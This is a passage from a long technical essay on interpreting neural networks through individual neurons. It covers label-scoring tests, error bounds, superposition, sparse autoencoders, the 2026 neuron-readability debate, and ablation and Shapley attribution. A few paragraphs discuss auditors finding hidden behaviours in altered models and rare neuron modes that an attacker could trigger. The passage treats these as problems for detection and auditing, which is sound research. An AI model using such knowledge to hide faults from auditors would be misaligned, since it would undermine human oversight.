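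Correlation fails when the sample favours strongly activating inputs but passes otherwise. In these experiments, the sample that favoured them consisted of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Simulation scores for language models have generally used this kind of sample, because a neuron might not fire at all on random text alone. The failure matches what Huang and colleagues found in GPT-4's descriptions, and it means that Transluce's figure of 0.61 is more useful for ranking candidate descriptions than for showing that any of them is true.

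Five scores passed both tests: correlation on evenly sampled inputs, IoU, F1, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The researchers also tried the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation averaged 0.88 and IoU 0.81, but correlation dropped to 0.66 with the sample of top and random inputs. Cosine similarity also did well, but it is risky to rely on because it is sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

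The deliberately spoiled labels resemble ordinary labelling mistakes. A label is too narrow if it names only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, and "bird" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on birds in flight. Tests based on generated images tend to favour narrow labels, because an image generated from the prompt "street" may contain a dog that nobody recorded. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, and even a good score can be wrong if the dataset is unrepresentative.

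### Guarantees and the lung-opacity neuron

Even a sound score is only an estimate from a limited sample. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts a standard argument from learning theory to calculate how far off it may be. Suppose a program compares a neuron with every concept on a finite list C, using n inputs drawn independently from some population. For accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate on the list lies within

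r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

of its true value in that population. The concept with the best estimate is then at most 2r worse than the best concept on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, r is about 0.023.

For IoU, n counts only the inputs where the neuron fires or the concept is present. The sport example has 550 such inputs, so r rises to about 0.10, a wide margin around an estimate of 0.27. If a concept is so rare that only ten of 10,000 sentences mention it, the margin for recall is about 0.73, and the estimate is close to worthless. To verify a label for a rare concept, researchers need to collect more examples of it.

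The researchers also measured stability, meaning whether a method gives a neuron the same label when the data change slightly. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement and labelled the neuron again on each. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Network Dissection gave a neuron its most frequent label in 79% of runs on average, and CLIP-Dissect in 67%. Results varied widely between networks, with Network Dissection averaging 91% in one more recent model and 28% in another. Labels could also change with the amount of data. CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "python" with 100 images, "sculpture" with 1,000, "reptiles" with 10,000 and "python" again with 50,000.

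The researchers propose reporting a set of labels rather than just one. They start with the most frequent label and add the next most frequent until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. They prove a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right concept. The right concept can be missing only if nearly all the runs chose a wrong one, which is unlikely when a single run is usually correct. The bound requires that the right concept be on the list of candidate concepts and that its true score be clearly higher than any other's. For CLIP-Dissect, the 100 repetitions add only about 30% to the running time, so there is little reason to omit them. But all the resamples come from the same original dataset, so resampling would not have revealed that BERT's neuron 221 looks quite different on Quora and in novels.

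The same paper's hypothetical X-ray neuron, labelled "lung opacity" but responding to hospital markings, is a hard test for these guarantees. Suppose one hospital marks the X-rays of its sickest patients, and a researcher has 1,000 images from there. The neuron fires on the 100 marked images, 90 of which show lung opacity, and 110 of the 1,000 images show opacity altogether. The label then has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.82 and an IoU of 0.75. Those are excellent values on a score that passes both sanity checks. If "hospital marking" is not on the list of concepts, the resampled datasets will probably keep returning "lung opacity".

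The error bounds would also hold, because they apply only to images from that hospital, where the label does predict the neuron's firing. At a second hospital that doesn't mark its X-rays, the neuron wouldn't fire for any cloudy lung. Someone would have to suspect the markings to catch the mistake beforehand, and then test the neuron on images that separate the two explanations, such as marked X-rays of healthy lungs or X-rays of cloudy lungs with the markings painted out.

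## Whether individual neurons are the right units to read

A neuron can have a true label only if it has a role that a short description can capture. From about 2020, many researchers began to doubt that most neurons have such a role, and they built tools that replace neurons with other units. In autumn 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

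### Cats, cars and superposition

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In a small model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer can't tell which of the things it responds to is present.

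The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading concepts over shared neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small artificial networks in which polysemantic neurons arise for this reason. A popular explainer, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, illustrates the idea with two neurons that hold five concepts. Suppose the concepts lie at equal angles around a circle, and the activations of neurons A and B give each concept's horizontal and vertical position.

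| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Boat | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neither neuron stands for anything by itself. Neuron A has a positive activation for dogs, apples and boats. A later layer can still compute how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the value in that concept's row and adding the two products. For an input with only a dog, dog scores 1, apple and boat score 0.31, and heart and eye score −0.81. The layer then subtracts 0.31 from every score and sets negative results to zero, which leaves only the dog score above zero.

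But if a dog and a heart appear together, their activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59. Dog and heart then score only 0.19 each, while apple, which is absent, scores 0.62. After the subtraction, the network detects only an apple.

A network can tolerate such mistakes if its concepts rarely occur together. Suppose the five concepts occur independently. If each is present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.1% of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, this rises to 81% and the scheme is useless. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so the hypothesis seemed plausible for language models.

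Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, a distinction made in the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In a network with two neurons and only two concepts, the first concept could set both neurons to 0.71, and the second could set them to 0.71 and −0.71. Each neuron would respond to both concepts, but the network could still represent them without interference. A neuron that fires on two things is therefore weak evidence that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons. Much of the 2026 dispute is about this difference between polysemanticity and superposition.

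### The scores of 2023

In 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and the results made most of them look uninterpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls this in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. By the project's most generous measure, 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons, or about 1.7%, were interpretable. For these neurons, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and real activations. The count depends partly on how well GPT-4 describes neurons, and it did worse at the task than people.

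Anthropic's result is harder to attribute to a weak describer. A human rater scored the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14 on a rubric. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. However, this was one very small model with 512 neurons, and it was unclear how far its problems would carry over to large models.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. On two quantitative measures and in a user study, the most important components gave fuller and more understandable explanations than the most important neurons.

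### What sparse autoencoders offered and what they cost

If concepts lie along directions that mix many neurons, one remedy is to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

and its training minimises

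|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fⱼ

Here f is the list of features, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h from them. Training sets the weights W and D and the constants b and c. The first term of the last line penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the five-concept example, a good autoencoder would turn the two activations into five features, one for each concept.

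*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* addresses polysemantic neurons. Anthropic used the same approach on its one-layer model, where the autoencoder turned 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, web requests and Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as far more interpretable.

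However, the researcher is now reading ĥ, an approximation of h. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, contains everything the features leave out. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but it also makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers can test how much this matters by replacing h with ĥ in the model and measuring the rise in loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

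By that test, the autoencoders of 2024 did badly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting just one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually degraded it to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Following a calculation through several layers requires inserting several. Bushnaq also argued that researchers had overlooked the damage because they reported loss on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power to reach. An autoencoder might miss half of a model's features, or nine in ten, and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Leo Gao, another researcher, basically agreed but also wanted to judge autoencoders by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the conversion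 into computing power was hard to do properly and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

This error matters especially when checking a model for a hidden fault, because the fault may be in the part that the autoencoder dropped, and the list of features will not show that it is missing. Neurons do not have this gap, since the model itself computes with them.

### Cammarata's case against the classic evidence

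Cammarata, who is now at Goodfire, helped to establish the view that networks are tangled, and the essay argues that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. On this reading, the neuron detects a single feature, which the labels "cat" and "car" misdescribed.

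A second piece of evidence was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

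Cammarata's strongest argument comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had seemed interpretable, which he blames on weak tools and on flaws in the architecture that later designs fixed. With those fixes, and with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks were coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car. Ordinary generalisation predicts this, whereas superposition predicts that a smaller network would pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. However, he judged interpretability himself, and image classifiers are much simpler than language models.

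Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He separately counts each neuron's positive and negative sides, which he calls poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

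He explains the offshoots by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, one neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

The 90% and 1.7% figures measure different things, so they do not show that neurons became fifty times clearer. OpenAI asked whether a description could predict a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether a judge thinks the things a neuron responds to belong together. He acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as one thing and on how far down the list of weak activations one looks. A *Titanic* neuron, for example, fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. In small samples limited to strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary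 mixtures closer to 97%. He does not think a single score is very important, but kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Measuring sparsity, roles and predictions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, has sharper tests, run on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

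Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations among the chosen experts' neurons to zero on each pass through the model. The loss rose by 2.9%, which means that a few neurons account for most of the computation at any moment. This does not make 92% of the neurons dispensable, because a different set is strong on each token. Over many texts, a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

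Bushnaq's complaint about linear scales also applies to the 2.9% rise in loss, which may be more harmful than it sounds. If the original loss were 2.0, the rise would be 0.058, and the model would give the right token about 6% less probability on average. The average can also hide concentrated damage. The same rise would result if one token in 86 became about 150 times less likely and every other prediction stayed the same.

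To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effect was much larger than the others'. This is better evidence that a neuron has a single function than a common theme in its top examples would be, because it concerns how the network uses the neuron. Some neurons were still polysemantic, such as one described in the appendix for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

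For the last set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that read only a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the passages that didn't make it fire were random texts. As with the simulation scores of 2023, random texts make this easy, because few of them closely resemble the passages that make the neuron fire. The judge would also produce many false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that make it fire and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that make the neuron fire, along with about 5,000 that don't.

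The simulation test is the most demanding of the set. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The researchers switch the neuron off, substitute the predicted activations, and measure how much of the resulting increase in the network's loss this reverses. The descriptions recovered 73% of what a perfect substitute would. Unlike a correlation, this score weights each error by its effect on the network's loss. But it covers only high activations, and even there the descriptions miss about a quarter of the recoverable effect.

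The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that they understood what drives a neuron to its maximum. But by the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues, knowing this reveals little about how the neuron behaves in the middle of its range.

### What a neuron contributes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine neurons by their outputs, because an MLP neuron's output vector is the same whatever makes it fire. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John", though the inputs alone look like an arbitrary mixture. Transluce's automatic description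 of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. They report that each fact is spread over many neurons, so making a model get it wrong usually requires changing many of them, but these neurons generally represent related concepts.

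These findings and the poor scores of 2023 can both be right, because a neuron can fire in several unrelated situations and still make the same contribution to the output in each. Knowing that contribution helps explain what the neuron just did, but is less help in predicting when it will act again. For example, a reader who knows that a neuron "adds John", but has seen only the Gospel cases, would not expect it to fire in a conversation about hacking.

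### Replies to the 2026 case

Cammarata's essay drew excitement and some irritation. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the outlook for interpretability, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports his complaint that it stretches the word "readable" too far. These objections concern the step from neurons to whole networks more than the neurons themselves, since a person could understand every neuron and still not understand what the network does with them. Cammarata concedes that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons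 matter.

The most detailed reply so far is about scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, researchers writing as inneratom-ai (2026) took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within it. They tested 23 open models, including 17 dense ones, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token. In each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose steeply.

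| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person reading one description per second would need 79 hours to read the labels of 286,000 neurons, and that would cover only one token. This somewhat overstates the work needed to investigate a single decision, which doesn't require preserving everything the model computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which makes it practical to trace single behaviours through them.

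The same reply shows that Goodfire's result is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, or 7.8%. The model Goodfire tested also has a shared expert that is always on, which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of all active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together instead reduces the share needed to stay within the budget to 12%.

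The researchers at inneratom-ai also noticed that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is. None of this work tests whether neurons have one main job. A model could rely on a few neurons that nobody understands, or on very many that are all easy to understand. In late November the group announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

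In another reply, the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The author lists kinds of text on which the findings might fail, including gibberish, odd tokens that make models behave erratically, system prompts, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The author also suggests that an explanation is worth having only if it predicts the model's behaviour better than a reading of the prompt does. The question about texts deserves to be taken seriously because the apparent meaning of BERT's neuron 221 changed from one collection of texts to the next.

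### Where superposition might remain

Some of the disagreement may come from looking for superposition in the wrong place. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that well-trained transformers near full capacity do use superposition to compress extra features, but in the residual stream.

She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, of the kind that produced the false apple, and that a network would probably gain too little from the machinery needed to correct it. She also cites an analysis of model weights that found fewer working components in MLP layers than neurons, whereas superposition would produce more. Her last reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right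 angles to one another, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has a single clear meaning.

If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while the connections between them remain hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trace this difficulty to the narrow stream through which all components communicate. Two components can appear strongly connected even if the model never uses the connection or the connection does slight harm. The authors still treat neurons as polysemantic, but the problem would persist even if every unit were perfectly clear. An auditor who sees two accurately labelled neurons with a large weight between them may infer a mechanism that doesn't exist.

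### What "one main job" would have to mean for an auditor

Neurons can be useful without being fully understood. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Finding a fault is easier than showing that there is none, because one informative neuron may be enough to find it, whereas someone who vouches for a model has to rule out effects that the neurons' labels do not mention.

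Describing a neuron by its "main" job can hide its other responses. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and a neuron labelled "do it yourself" still reacts a little to the letters "iy", from which it developed. It might then react to an applicant called Priya. Cammarata could fairly count this as one job with a related offshoot, since the neuron's history explains it. But an auditor would need to know about the offshoot beforehand, and could not have predicted it from the label, even if the connection is recognisable afterwards.

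Rare firings are a problem because harmful behaviour is often rare too. If one firing in 10,000 belongs to a second mode, a researcher who examines 1,000 random firings has less than a 10% chance of seeing that mode. The researcher would need to examine about 30,000 firings for a 95% chance. Such a neuron would correctly count as having one main job in any of the 2026 studies. But if the rare mode responds to a phrase that an attacker can type, its frequency in ordinary text does not indicate how often it will matter.

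Weak activations can matter because their effects add up. A thousand neurons that each move a score by 0.01 in the same direction together move it by 10, more than a single neuron that moves it by 3. Goodfire's experiment suggests that weak activations together contribute little to the prediction of ordinary text, but decisions near a threshold are more sensitive to small changes. If the loan model's probability of the word "approve" falls from 52% to 48%, the loss on that token rises by only 0.08 if "approve" was right, yet the applicant is refused.

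When a neuron fires weakly, its effect may be different from the effect of a strong firing, not just smaller. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third. These results show that a correct label for a neuron's strong firings need not describe its weak ones, and that correct labels for two neurons need not predict what they do together. Because Hewitt designed the vectors to behave this way, they don't show how common the problem is among neurons in ordinary networks.

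Some neurons have no good label. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B lack a good explanation. The same share in Llama-3.1-8B would be between 18,000 and 37,000 poles. Whether this matters depends on how much of a given decision passes through those poles.

An auditor could rely on a narrower claim than any of the 2026 figures. The claim would apply to a specified set of inputs, such as a year of the bank's own applications and texts designed to cause trouble, and to the neuron's whole range of activation. It would include how much of the neuron's effect on the loan decision falls outside the description and how large the worst single exception was. A neuron that fires on several unrelated things could meet this standard if the description listed them all, and having one obvious function would not guarantee that a neuron met it.

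## Which neurons a decision depends on

Even if a neuron in a chest X-ray model fires only on cloudy lungs and its label has passed every test, the model may not use that neuron. A neuron affects the output only through later layers, which may give its signal almost no weight, cancel it with an opposite signal, or get the same information from another neuron. To learn whether the neuron matters to a diagnosis, a researcher has to change its activation and see how the output changes, or estimate that change mathematically.

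### Switching neurons off

The direct method is ablation, which means holding a neuron's activation at a fixed value and running the network again on the same inputs with the same weights. The value is usually zero or the neuron's average activation, and the choice can change the result. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, holding it at its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes the 5 that later layers normally receive. Holding a neuron at its average tests whether the network's output depends on how that neuron's activation varies between inputs.

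Early work used ablation to ask whether the neurons that look most meaningful are the ones a network needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit in several image classifiers a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. In most image classifiers a "unit" is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

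Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less damage. They concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

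Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class. One unit in a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. Selectivity did predict how much a unit mattered to the class that depended on it most. This measure slightly overstates a unit's importance, because the worst of 365 results, each from 200 images, will partly reflect chance. But chance would not explain why the most affected classes matched what the units responded to.

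Someone who wants to explain a particular decision should therefore look at that decision, or at similar ones, rather than at overall accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that gains on some classes can cancel losses on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

Ablating groups of neurons gives clearer results. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a place classifier by how important each was for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. The network was tested on telling ski resorts from all other places, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

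| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could hardly recognise ski resorts without these 20 units, but it did almost as well as before when they were the only units left in that layer. The other classes showed the same pattern. Bau and colleagues measured accuracy on different images from the training images they had used to rank the units, so chance features of the training images don't explain the result. They also tested a network that generates pictures. Removing 20 "tree" units erased more than half of the tree area in scenes of churches, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors where a door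 was plausible, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky, so a neuron's effect depends on the activity of the other neurons.

### When another neuron can take over

Removing neurons one at a time can be misleading if some of them carry the same information. Suppose an invented network has three neurons, A, B and C, and its accuracy is measured in points above chance. A and B carry the same information, so with C switched off the network scores 30 points whether A, B or both are on. C always adds 10, so the full network scores 40. Removing only A or only B leaves the score at 40, but removing both lowers it to 10.

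If a researcher removes neuron A from the full network, the score stays at 40 because B compensates for the loss. The same happens in reverse if the researcher removes B. Removing C lowers the score by 10 points. From these tests, the researcher would conclude that only C matters, although removing A and B together would lower the score by 30 points. To discover this, the researcher would have to think of testing that pair. Three neurons have only eight on-off combinations to test, but 300 neurons have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

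*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes some of the conflicting results about selective units to reliance on single-unit ablation. It adds that ablation can show only what a trained network uses, not whether the network had to develop such units. To test whether networks need them, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. A network may therefore depend on a readable neuron only because of how its training happened to go, and another network that makes the same decisions may have no such neuron.

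### Attribution with gradients

Ablation needs a separate run for every neuron or group, while gradient-based attribution estimates the effects of all the neurons at once. A neuron's gradient measures how fast the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A single backward pass computes this gradient for every neuron, and multiplying it by the neuron's activation estimates the neuron's contribution to the output.

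This estimate can fail for the same reason as single ablation. Let a, b and c be the activations of the three neurons, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the network's score is

F(a, b, c) = min(30, 30a + 30b) + 10c

When all three activations are 1, the first term is at its maximum. A slightly lower value of a would not change that term, so A's slope is zero, and so is B's.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, average the slope over a whole path instead. The path runs from a baseline x′, such as all zeros, to the actual values x:

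IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the integral, α rises from 0 to 1, which moves all the values together from the baseline to where they are now. In the example, A's slope is 30 until the activations reach one half and zero after that, so its average is 15. B also gets 15 and C gets 10. These add up to 40, the difference between the full network's score and the baseline's, as the method guarantees.

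The original method assigned shares to a network's inputs, such as pixels. Researchers have since adapted it to hidden neurons in several slightly different ways, and not all of these versions keep this guarantee. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline comes from a second input instead of zeros, a neuron with the same activation on both inputs gets no credit, even if the network could not work without it.

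### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed another way of dividing credit in 1953, for players who earn a reward together. Applied to neurons, it amounts to switching them on in a random order, recording how much each one adds when its turn comes, and averaging over all possible orders. For n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

V(S) is the network's performance with only the neurons in the set S switched on, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out neuron i. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

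Neuron A can join four sets. It adds 30 to the empty set, nothing to {B}, 30 to {C} and nothing to {B, C}. Two of these sets have one member, so their terms count half. The sum is 30 + 0 + 15 + 0 = 45, and dividing by 3 gives 15. B is interchangeable with A and also gets 15, while C gets 10 because it adds 10 to every set.

| Question about the neuron | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the full network lose without it? | 0 | 0 | 10 |
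| How much does it achieve alone? | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| What is its integrated gradient, starting from zero? | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| What is its Shapley value? | 15 | 15 | 10 |

All of these numbers are correct, but C matters most according to the first row and least according to the others. Calling neuron A "responsible" for a decision might mean that the decision would have been different without A, that A was enough to produce it, or that A deserves a certain share of the credit. Here the first claim is false and the other two are true. An engineer who deleted A because of its Shapley value of 15 would see no change. A neuron that always adds 15 would also have a Shapley value of 15, but deleting it would lower performance by 15 points. A claim of responsibility is therefore clear only if it includes the measure of performance, what replaces the neuron's activation, and which other neurons stay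 on.

### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used the Shapley value to divide the performance of large image classifiers among their neurons. They chose it because it is the only method of division that meets certain conditions of fairness. A neuron that never changes the performance gets zero, and two neurons that are interchangeable in every setting get equal values. If the performance is a sum of several measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values for each measure. Hospitals that may not share patient data could therefore each calculate the values on their own patients and combine the results.

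An exact calculation is impossible for Inception-v3, the larger of their two networks, which has 17,216 filters. They estimated the values by removing filters in random order, replacing each removed filter's output with its average. Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its filters are gone, so they stopped each run there. They also kept sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Even with these shortcuts, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Since a filter adds almost nothing to a network that has already stopped working, nearly all of its value comes from networks with at least nine tenths of their filters on.

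Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also calculated values for single classes. One of the critical filters for "zebra" responds to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responds to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, probably because the two often appear together in photographs. Attribution shows that the network uses this arm detector to recognise dumbbells, which a label alone would not show, since a network might contain an arm detector for other reasons.

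Ghorbani and Zou then turned to errors against minorities. SqueezeNet, a smaller network trained on celebrity photographs to classify faces as male or female, was 98% accurate on similar photographs. On a set of faces that represents Black and white women and men equally, it was right for only 54.7% of the Black women. They measured performance by accuracy on this set and removed the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy for white women also rose substantially, while accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. Neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, reached an average of 88.7% after removing 105 filters, many more than Neuron Shapley needed.

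They found the filters with half of the balanced images and tested the change on the other half, so the improvement holds for faces like these. The network still misclassified almost one in five Black women. The method also requires a balanced test set with correct labels, so someone must already suspect the bias and know whom it affects. It identifies filters whose removal helps, but doesn't explain what they detect or why they cause errors. That may be enough to repair a model, but it would tell a person very little about why the network misclassified their face.

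In a final experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that let an attacker fool Inception-v3 with tiny changes to an image. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 7 points, although an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack. The ranking of filters by how much they helped the attacker had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for ordinary accuracy, so which neurons count as responsible depends heavily on what one measures. Ghorbani and Zou compare their method to finding the part that made a car break down and call it a step towards more accountable deep learning. The comparison suits repairing models better than accountability, which also requires someone who must answer for the outcome.

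### Neurons for facts

Language models raised the question of whether a few neurons hold a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each MLP neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄) / ∂w dα

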